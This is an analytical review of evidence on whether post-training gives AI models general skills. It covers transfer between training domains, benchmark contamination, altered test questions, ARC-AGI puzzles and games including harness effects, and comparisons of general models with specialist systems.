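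Similarity between domains explains part of the pattern, since mathematics and code both involve exact, step-by-step procedures. But it can't explain why transfer is stronger in one direction than the other. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on logic raised mathematics scores by 24.2 points, while training on mathematics raised logic scores by only 9.0. The pre-training data offers a better explanation, because Qwen3-4B-Base was probably pre-trained on far more mathematics than logic puzzles and so had more mathematical knowledge to draw on. Not every study finds the same asymmetry. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates guaranteed levels of accuracy rather than comparing raw scores, reports that mathematics was the most useful domain to train on but the hardest to improve by training on other domains.

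### Bringing out knowledge or building a skill

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates elicitation, in which training makes existing but unreliable behaviour more likely, from creation, in which training extends the range of behaviour the model can produce. A successful transfer experiment can be explained by either one. Transfer by elicitation is mostly evidence about pre-training. Transfer by creation, where practice builds a skill that works in several domains, is better evidence for a new kind of generality.

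The best-known evidence that training can draw out abilities a model already has comes from experiments with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse.

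Some of that knowledge was of the test problems themselves. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards mainly to this contamination, because only correct rewards consistently improved results on new problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B. Most of the transfer experiments above used Qwen models, and several used MATH-500, so their gains on that test are weaker evidence than gains on freshly generated problems.

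Contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found them on newly generated arithmetic problems with OLMo-2. The model's developers publish copies saved throughout training, and the paper compared one from the end of general pre-training with one from shortly after, when the developers had begun adding more selective, task-focused data. Both copies trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The earlier copy started at 2.5% and never finished above 9.5%. The later one started at 13.5%, and the best of its 16 runs reached 80%, although the average gain was only 4.5 points.

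The starting score is a poor guide to this potential. Two other OLMo copies both started at 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. An experiment may therefore find no transfer because its model was not yet ready for it, or a lot because its model needed little further training.

Giving models repeated attempts at a problem is another way to distinguish the two readings. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and training raises this to 40%. With 256 attempts, both versions have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If the original model catches up like this, training has made a solution more reliable without adding a new one. Cheng and colleagues saw this on a mathematics competition, where the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. But the trained 32-billion-parameter model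 stayed ahead of its original throughout, and trained models of both sizes solved logic puzzles that the original models could not solve. The success rates at each number of attempts also changed when the researchers made the models' word choices more random, so they don't mark a fixed limit of ability.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) report one of the strongest results for a reusable skill. They post-trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model only on logic puzzles, with no mathematics. They tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded.

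| Stage of training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before the puzzles | 16% |
| After imitating worked puzzle solutions | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions (in place of the ordinary kind) | 36% |

The model's written reasoning also changed. Before the puzzles, it almost never proposed a tentative idea in a mathematics problem or abandoned one that had failed, but afterwards it did both. Ordinary reinforcement learning then lengthened its chains of calculation and checking but suppressed these exploratory habits, and the bonus restored them. The model seems to have carried a general method of working from puzzles to mathematics. However, the worked solutions came from a stronger DeepSeek model, so the habits may have originated in that model's training. Maniparambil and colleagues also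 point out that the model already had the mathematical knowledge.

To remove the influence of pre-training, researchers have to start with an untrained model. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this in *Procedural Pretraining*, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They first trained the models on short exercises with meaningless symbols, such as sorting them or removing duplicates, and then on ordinary data. These models needed 55% of the ordinary text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach the same loss as models trained without the exercises.

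The exercises contained no facts about the world, so coverage can't explain the saving. In smaller tests, the benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols, so the structure of the exercises mattered. The experiments also measure how quickly a model learns something new, which is the kind of evidence needed to judge intelligence by Chollet's definition. But the skills are elementary, and the results don't show that practice at spreadsheets would help a large model with contract law.

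Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both readings can be right, depending on what the model can do before training. If the model already finds complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes it find them more often. If it can do every step but cannot combine them, training may teach it to do so. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned to calculate *f*(*g*(*x*)) after practising *f* and *g* only separately, then transferred the ability to combine functions to new settings. If the model cannot do the steps, it needs other training first.

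In Qu's own experiments with three small models, some models knew every step but never produced a complete solution during training, so they received no reward and did not improve. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to get them started. This fits the results from larger models fairly well. Those models improve at mathematics after almost any practice because they can already do much of it, but to improve at unfamiliar logic puzzles they need practice on the puzzles themselves.

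### What small models can tell us about the largest

Larger models did not reliably show more transfer in these experiments, most of which used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and none of which went above 72 billion. Tan and colleagues saw little transfer even at 72 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion, and Hu and colleagues found that gains within the practised domain grew faster with size than gains outside it. Models above the tested range might still show more transfer, because they have more knowledge for training to bring out and may be better at detecting that two problems have the same structure.

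The variety of training domains may matter more for transfer than size does. In these experiments, researchers isolate transfer by training on a single domain, whereas developers of leading models train on many. Training on a hundred domains could teach a model habits that also work in new ones, instead of the peculiarities it may learn from just one. Cheng and colleagues found that training on a mixture of six domains worked about as well as training on each separately, and sometimes better. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents transferred better to new environments when researchers added small amounts of irrelevant information to what the agents saw in training. Neither result shows what happens with a hundred domains.

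Reports on larger models offer some indirect evidence. According to *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company ByteDance, the model's reasoning ability came mainly from problems with checkable answers and could generalise to problems without them. But ByteDance trained the model on both types, so its final scores don't measure how much ability transferred from one to the other. The same difficulty applies to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), whose reinforcement learning combined mathematics, coding, science and logic.

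Some developers now train separate specialist models and then combine them. *Motif 3* (2026) trained seven specialists and used them to teach a single general model, each giving feedback on its own domain. *REGEN* (2026) describes this approach as the state of the art for training across many domains. If practice in one domain greatly improved all the others, there would be less need for seven specialists. But *REGEN* also gives a practical reason for the approach, which is that training in separate domains is simpler and more flexible than building one system for all of them.

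Combining specialists can be difficult. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 models taught by several specialists did no better than models taught by the best single specialist, and gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Feedback on following instructions had dominated the training, and reducing its weight helped. The poor result was therefore at least partly due to this imbalance and does not show that the skills were incompatible.

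A developer could test transfer in a leading model more directly by leaving one domain, such as contract law, out of its usual post-training and comparing it with a version that included that domain. If both versions did almost equally well on new legal problems, and much better than the model before post-training, most of the improvement would have come from training on other domains. To learn whether the improvement was a new skill or better use of existing knowledge, the developer would also need to know how much contract law was in the pre-training data.

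## What happens when familiar tests are altered or replaced

Anyone can change the test a model takes, even though only its developer can leave a domain out of its training. Researchers can alter questions that models already answer well and see whether the score falls, or write tasks so unusual that no model is likely to have trained on anything similar. Both methods are meant to separate what a model can work out from what it has seen before.

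### Old questions with new numbers

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models were scoring above 95%. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made some questions harder by adding clauses, and gave others a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

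| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. Some of their evidence is weak. New names and numbers barely changed GPT-4o's score. Chance alone would produce the variation in scores between the 50 versions, which they took as a sign of fragility. A model that gets 79% of questions right should vary by about √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or 4 percentage points, between sets of 100 questions, and Gemma2-9B varied by 3. Extra clauses also make a question harder, so lower scores are expected.

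The results with an irrelevant clause are better evidence. Adding one such clause lowered o1-preview's score by about 15 points, although adding two relevant clauses did not lower it. In further tests on a few models, putting eight worked versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, often failed to help. School problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a model may have wrongly guessed that the question's author meant the extra fact to be used. Even so, it followed a habit that suits typical school problems instead of answering the question as written.

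Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and kept the new set, GSM1k, private. To check that the two sets were equally hard, they measured how many problems from each people could solve in 15 minutes. The averages were 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k. When other people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

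The worst models scored 8% lower on the new set. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size. The models with the largest drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the original problems, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems. But the best models of the time scored about the same on both sets, and even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

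So memorised answers inflated some scores but could not explain most of the models' success. We can't learn much more from GSM1k, because its problems are deliberately the same kind as the old ones. A model should do equally well on both sets whether it had learned to reason in general or had practised thousands of school arithmetic problems and could do little else.

### Familiar tasks with new rules

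In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks rather than only writing new examples. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8, the same sum is 100, because 7 + 2 makes nine, which is carried to the next column. The method of adding column by column stays the same. They also asked models to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and to work in a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

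A model might fail an altered task because it has misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues included a simple check with each task. For base-9 arithmetic, they asked which number follows a given one. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar ones. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill at these tasks but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

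People would also make more mistakes in base 9 at first, so a drop in accuracy shows that performance depends partly on familiarity, as it does for any learner. The size of the drop matters more than whether there is one. If a model passed the check but then scored at chance, it would have learned nothing usable about addition beyond base 10. These models did worse than in base 10 but better than chance.

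All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that puzzling failures persist as models improve, but one of her main examples is the kiwi problem. In the 2024 results, stronger models were already much less sensitive to most of the changes.

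A similar comparison from 2026 used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because models may have seen old vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. We can't attribute the whole drop to familiarity, because the newer vulnerabilities may simply be harder to exploit and nobody matched the two sets as carefully as Zhang and colleagues did. But Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was larger on the new vulnerabilities than on the old ones, which would be odd if the lead came only from having seen more of the old test.

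Researchers can also remove information from a question. Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, found that leading models often still answered medical questions correctly when key inputs such as images were missing. A model that needs the scan to make its diagnosis should do much worse without it. One that doesn't may be relying on the wording of the question or on similar cases in its training data. Doctors can sometimes guess a diagnosis from the written history too, so a correct answer without the image isn't always a fault, but it does mean that the original score didn't measure only how well the model reads scans.

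### Puzzles that nobody could prepare for

Chollet took the second approach in 2019 with the puzzles now called ARC-AGI, which he designed to test learning rather than knowledge. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling every closed shape with colour, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts.

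Every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles require only ideas that children acquire by about age four, such as what counts as an object and how to count small numbers, and no language or facts about the world. These features were meant to make knowledge and practice much less useful. The organisers also keep some puzzles secret for official scoring.

The puzzles are much easier for people than they were for early AI systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original secret set. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in 2025, two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle and at least two of them solved it, though this doesn't mean the average person would score 100%. In the 2025 competition, which limited the hardware entries could use, the best entry solved 24% of the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

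Some very small programs also did surprisingly well. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no pre-training. It starts from random values, trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes on one graphics card, then starts again for the next. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% in ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, solved 45% and 8%. Neither can do anything except these puzzles, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI is not evidence of generality in the sense of doing many things. By Chollet's standard, though, CompressARC's 20% is impressive, because it learned each rule from only a handful of examples.

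### How the puzzles became a target

A secret test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on the same kind of puzzle. Once ARC-AGI became well known, they had good reason to do this, and by late 2025 four leading laboratories were publishing their scores on it. In November 2025 The Decoder reported results from the company Poetiq suggesting that the first version of ARC-AGI was effectively solved.

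Chollet and colleagues found signs that ARC-AGI puzzles were well represented in training data. They give models each grid as rows of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or that the numbers stand for colours. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and later matched magenta with 6, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. They could not tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised the score. They still thought that reasoning models had shown some ability to deal with new problems, provided that their training had covered the broader subject.

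Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best competition entry solved 91.25% of ARC-AGI-2's secret puzzles this year, up from 24.03%. Programs, including ones that run without internet access, have made real progress at solving the puzzles, but the test no longer measures what it did in 2019. After years of competitions, published solutions and artificial training puzzles, a score of 91% may mostly measure skill at a familiar kind of task, whereas a score of 20% by a system whose developers had never seen such puzzles would have been good evidence that it could learn something new.

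ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The table gives some of the scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and the month each model was listed.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
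| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and are two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but they are 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 scores do not all come from the same testing conditions, which may explain some of the gap, but no one could have predicted such a large gap from the older tests.

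### Games without instructions

At each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the player uses on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means completing every level using no more actions than the baseline. A model can finish a level and still score poorly on it if it wastes many actions.

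ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The first AI scores were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By July the best verified score was 7.8%, from GPT-5.6 Sol.

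The setup around the model mattered a great deal. A harness is the software that gives a model its information, stores what it needs to remember and carries out its actions. According to The Decoder, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI instead let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material rather than cutting it off. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that it avoided company-specific settings so that it could compare models fairly.

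In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness that has a model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the harness scored about 99% on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

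Neither group retrained the models, so the earlier low scores greatly underestimated what the models could do with help. But the help included a method of investigation, which the player was meant to supply. Zeng and colleagues also developed their system on games that anyone can study. When a game went badly, they replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to companies' servers during testing. ARC Prize used two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

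| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's 99.9% therefore comes from using the provider adapter, at a cost of about $19,000 for the whole test. OpenAI's announcement lists this score next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months. The table also shows that memory mattered more than thinking time, because Astra scored almost perfectly with the adapter at every level of effort.

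The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the adapter is arguably closer to how people play, since a person doesn't forget their reasoning after each move. ARC Prize now reports both, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should manage with the standard harness.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This is a serious problem for the view that foundation models can only repeat what they have practised, because Astra had to discover the rules during play.

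Two reasons for caution remain. First, the public games had been available since March, so developers could have trained models on them or on similar games of their own. Such training could teach a model useful habits for exploring a secret game, though not the game's rules. Second, the score counts only the actions inside a game. If it also counted earlier knowledge and practice, as Chollet's definition does, Astra's advantage over a person would be much less clear. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

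Agents also mastered the new format faster than the old one. ARC-AGI-3 is saturated eight months after its release, and ARC Prize is considering what to test next. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on a publicly available Qwen model and run on a single graphics card without internet access. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard in nine hours. Frieder attributes this score to many separate design and training choices rather than any single one.

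### Rules of thumb or a model of the world

Test scores can't show for certain what happens inside a model. According to one account, a language model is a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb that each work for some inputs, with no general procedure behind them. Mitchell, who has written about this account, gives an older example of such a rule in her essay for The Yale Review. A network trained in 2018 to recognise malignant skin lesions was very accurate, but it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, as doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often did.

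The rival account is that models learn world models, internal representations of how some part of the world works, and can apply them to cases that were not in their training data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting text well enough requires a world model.

Each account has some support from studies of models' internal workings. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the parts of several language models that do simple sums. They found a small set of units that each responded to a particular pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and made matching answers more likely. Together these units explained most of the models' accuracy, and the researchers found no single method like the one taught in school. A model that adds this way should do well at ordinary sums and badly in base 9, much as Wu and colleagues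 observed.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, offers contrary evidence. They trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only lists of moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They could still work out which pieces were on which squares from the activity inside the model. When they altered this internal record of the board, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered position. This is stronger evidence than finding the record alone, because it shows that the model used the record to make its predictions.

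Both accounts can be true. A model might track a board using many small rules, or have a good world model of one subject and only rules of thumb for another. A world model also does not make a system general, since the Othello model had one and could only play Othello.

Astra's notes are the most interesting recent evidence. ARC Prize found that Astra developed a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When ARC Prize gave it tools for writing programs, Astra built one to find routes through a maze, added others to handle combat and predict patrol movements, and checked its predictions against what happened. Astra wrote the rules for each game after encountering it, so this behavior is hard to describe as a bag of fixed rules. But the network that produced the notes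 could still work by heuristics, a world model or some mixture.

Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, welcomed the notes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize also acknowledges that its games are a limited guide to such tasks, because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and every game has a fixed goal.

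## How general models compare with systems built for one task

Another way to test the two positions is to compare foundation models with specialists on the specialists' own tasks. In theory, the best possible specialist can never lose on its own task, even to a fully general model. A foundation model's loss to a smaller specialist therefore doesn't by itself show that the foundation model is only an enlarged narrow system.

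### Why the best specialist cannot lose

A specialist takes an input *x*, such as a patient's record, and predicts an answer. A foundation model also needs to know the task *t*, so we can write its prediction as *P*(*x*, *t*). Suppose we fix the task as "will this patient return to hospital within 30 days?" The prediction then depends only on *x*, so the foundation model has become a specialist. The best specialist must be at least as good as this one:

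lowest error of any specialist on *t* ≤ error of *P* on *t*.

McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026) state in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* that the best possible foundation model does no better on a task than the best possible model built for that task. They call this result trivial and already known, but include it to dispel the idea that foundation models are better at the optimum. Without a size limit, the two models tie, because both give the true probability of every answer. If both have the same size limit, the foundation model still can't do better, because it must also do well on other tasks, and that requirement can only reduce the number of models to choose from.

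A foundation model can also lose accuracy because its instructions are vague. McDermott and colleagues give the example of a model asked to "predict readmission" when some users mean within 7 days and others within 30. For a patient who will return on day 20, the right answer is no for the first group and yes for the second. If the two groups are equally common, even a perfect model can be right about this patient at most half the time.

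These results concern the best possible models, which training rarely finds. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, trained a 27.6-million-parameter network to grade diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the back of the eye, using a collection of 2,264 photographs. The network reached 79.0% accuracy when it started from random parameters and 99.2% when it started from parameters already trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. Both versions had the same design and size, so they had the same best possible solution, but pre-training made it much easier to find.

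Pre-training also helped when there were many labelled images. It raised average accuracy by at least 9 points on all three tasks that used colour photographs of the eye, and two of those datasets had more than 100,000 images. McDermott and colleagues conclude that any advantage of foundation models must come from efficiency, ease of learning, flexibility or extra capacity. People usually want the first three from a general system.

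### Small tuned models against large general ones

Small specialized models have beaten large general models at relation extraction, the task of identifying how two names marked in a sentence are related. In "Ada Lovelace was born in London", for example, the answer is place of birth. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tuned small language models on this task and compared them with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The large models received a list of permitted answers, but no training on the task and no worked examples.

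The score was

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of reported relations that are correct, and recall is the share of actual relations that the model finds. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks of news, web and encyclopedia text.

| Model | Parameters | Tuned on the task? | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | Yes | 0.844 |
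| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | Yes | 0.828 |
| RoBERTa, an older language model | 0.125 billion | Yes, separately for each benchmark | 0.826 |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | No | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Undisclosed | No | 0.662 |

On SemEval-2010 Task 8, one of the seven benchmarks, the tuned models scored 0.88 by the official measure and the large models scored 0.70. The best tuned model beat GPT-5.4 by a small margin on CoNLL04, which has only five kinds of relation (0.995 against 0.926), and by a much larger one on REBEL, which has 268 (0.921 against 0.684). Part of the difficulty may be working out how each benchmark's creators used their labels, which isn't clear from a list of label names. If so, the large models lost points partly because their instructions were vague, as in the readmission example.

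Christou and Tsoumakas ran GPT-5.4 without reasoning, so it could probably score higher than 0.693. The two tuned language models at the top of the table had two worked examples in each prompt, but the examples do not explain the gap, since a version of Llama-3.2 tuned and tested without them still averaged 0.821.

Each specialist in this comparison began as a pre-trained language model, unlike narrow systems such as AlphaGo. For the Llama and Qwen models, tuning trained additional parameters equal to less than 4% of the original number. The experiment therefore compares small foundation models that were tuned on the task with large ones that were not. It shows that tuning can matter more than size, but not whether the large models are general.

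The small models took little computing power to train and run. Tuning a model with less than a billion parameters took about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the tuned model can run on the user's own computer, which helps with confidential text. The main expense is labelling, because each tuning run used up to 200,000 labelled examples. The large models needed no labelled examples, so they are the obvious choice for someone who wants to look for a new kind of relation.

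Some of the small models were also brittle. Those with fewer than a billion parameters averaged 0.778 when the prompts included two worked examples during both tuning and testing, but 0.373 when the researchers left the examples out of the test prompts. One model with 3 billion parameters answered with labels from a different benchmark and scored 0.277.

### General and medical models on medical images

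Researchers working with medical images have also tuned the general models, which makes the comparison fairer. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 12 datasets that included X-rays, tissue samples, and photographs of skin and eyes. They compared general models with related medical models, such as Google's Gemma 3 with MedGemma. Most of these medical models cover many kinds of image, so they specialize in a field rather than a single task.

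For diagnosis, Zhong and colleagues adapted a model by leaving its network unchanged and training only a simple classifier on its output. They scored the model by how often it ranked a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 50%. For questions about images, they measured accuracy. The table gives the average differences.

| Comparison | Diagnosis | Questions about images |
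|---|---|---|
| Both models as released | Medical ahead by 4 points (could be chance) | Medical ahead by 7 points |
| General model adapted, medical model as released | General ahead by 18 points | General ahead by 9 points |
| Both adapted, on kinds of image unfamiliar to the medical models | General ahead by 5 points (could be chance) | General ahead by 6 points |

The differences in the middle row are large mostly because only the general models received labelled examples. On chest X-rays, adaptation raised their average from 50.4%, no better than guessing, to 84.5%. They had evidently learned to represent useful features of an X-ray, but could not use them for diagnosis without labelled examples.

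When both models were adapted, medical pre-training gave no advantage on unfamiliar kinds of image and may have reduced performance. This supports the view that what models learn from broad training can be reused. However, the developers of the general models have only partly disclosed their training data, so some of the result could be due to similar images in that data.

General models can sometimes be adapted with little data. On a collection of eye photographs with only 364 training images, the adapted general models averaged 77.9%, compared with 75.9% for the best medical model as released. That lead is uncertain because the test set had only 56 images. Zhong and colleagues did not vary the number of training images, so we don't know how few would have been enough.

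### Tables, graphs and time series

General language models compare less well with specialised models when the data are not naturally text. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, networks of linked items, time series, molecules and proteins. Language models were competitive when a table came with very few labelled examples, and when a network's items had useful written descriptions, but Rezaee found no evidence that they could replace specialised models in general.

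General models often lack useful assumptions that are built into specialised designs. In a social network, for instance, the order in which we list people doesn't matter, and some specialised models give the same answer whatever the order. A language model has to learn this, because it reads the network as a sequence of words. In one study that Rezaee cites, researchers changed only how they wrote the network out as text, and accuracy varied by between 5 and 62 points, depending on the task.

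Rezaee also describes researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry who independently tried language-based methods, found them inadequate, and added structural information or tools back in. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has been "relocated rather than eliminated". For example, a language model may now write a program that calls a specialised forecasting method. Such a system can handle many kinds of problem, but its forecasting accuracy comes from the specialised method. One person selected all the papers for the review, so its overall judgement is less secure than the individual experiments it cites.

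These failures show that text is a poor format for some data, but they don't rule out general models for such data. TabPFN, a model for tables, contains no language model. It is trained in advance on a huge variety of artificial prediction problems, then makes predictions about a new table by using labelled rows as examples. Although it is specialised for tables, it is quite general in what it can predict from them.

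### When a field has its own foundation model

Some developers build foundation models for a single field, and the main question is whether these do better than something simpler. One example is RETFound, which has 303 million parameters and was pre-trained on images of the retina. Isztl and colleagues compared it with networks less than a tenth of its size that had been pre-trained on everyday photographs, training every model on the same four diagnostic tasks.

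RETFound came first on only one of the four tasks, grading diabetic retinopathy, with 71.2% accuracy. On retinal scans showing eight categories of eye condition, it scored 97.3% and the best small network scored 98.0%. On macular edema, RETFound scored 99.1% and the best small network 99.2%, which may be a difference of one photograph. The researchers tested each model on the comparison images during training and reported its best result, so all the scores are probably a little high.

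These results are evidence that pre-training on pictures of dogs and furniture can be almost as useful for diagnosing eye disease as pre-training on images of retinas. They don't support training from scratch, because much of the small networks' success came from pre-training. The extra resources RETFound requires seem justified only for the hardest task, where the five grades are difficult to tell apart and some are much rarer than others.

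A simple comparison can also show that the part of a system that uses the most computation contributes nothing. In another study that Rezaee cites, Tan and others took three well-known forecasting systems built around language models and removed the language model from each. The stripped-down systems were far smaller and took as little as a thousandth of the time to train and run, yet their forecasts were as good or better. Without this check, the original systems' accuracy would have looked like evidence that knowledge of language transfers to forecasting.

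### What a specialist's win says about generality

The best specialist can at least match a general model on the specialist's own task, so a specialist's win is compatible with both positions on whether scale makes models general. A buyer can use the result to choose a system for that task. To judge generality, we also need to know how each system performs on other tasks and how much help it needs to learn them.

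In *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model*, Kalkhof, Ihm and colleagues (2026) present a tiny model that outlines organs, bones and muscles in CT scans. They trained it on 15 body parts and compared it with MedSAM, a medical model more than 400 times larger. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area where the predicted and correct outlines overlap, divided by the sum of their two areas. A perfect outline scores 1.

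| Body parts | Tiny model | MedSAM |
|---|---|---|
| 15 that the tiny model trained on | 0.845 | 0.758 |
| 6 that it did not train on | 0.604 | 0.734 |
| Lower lobe of the left lung (one of the six) | 0.730 | 0.791 |
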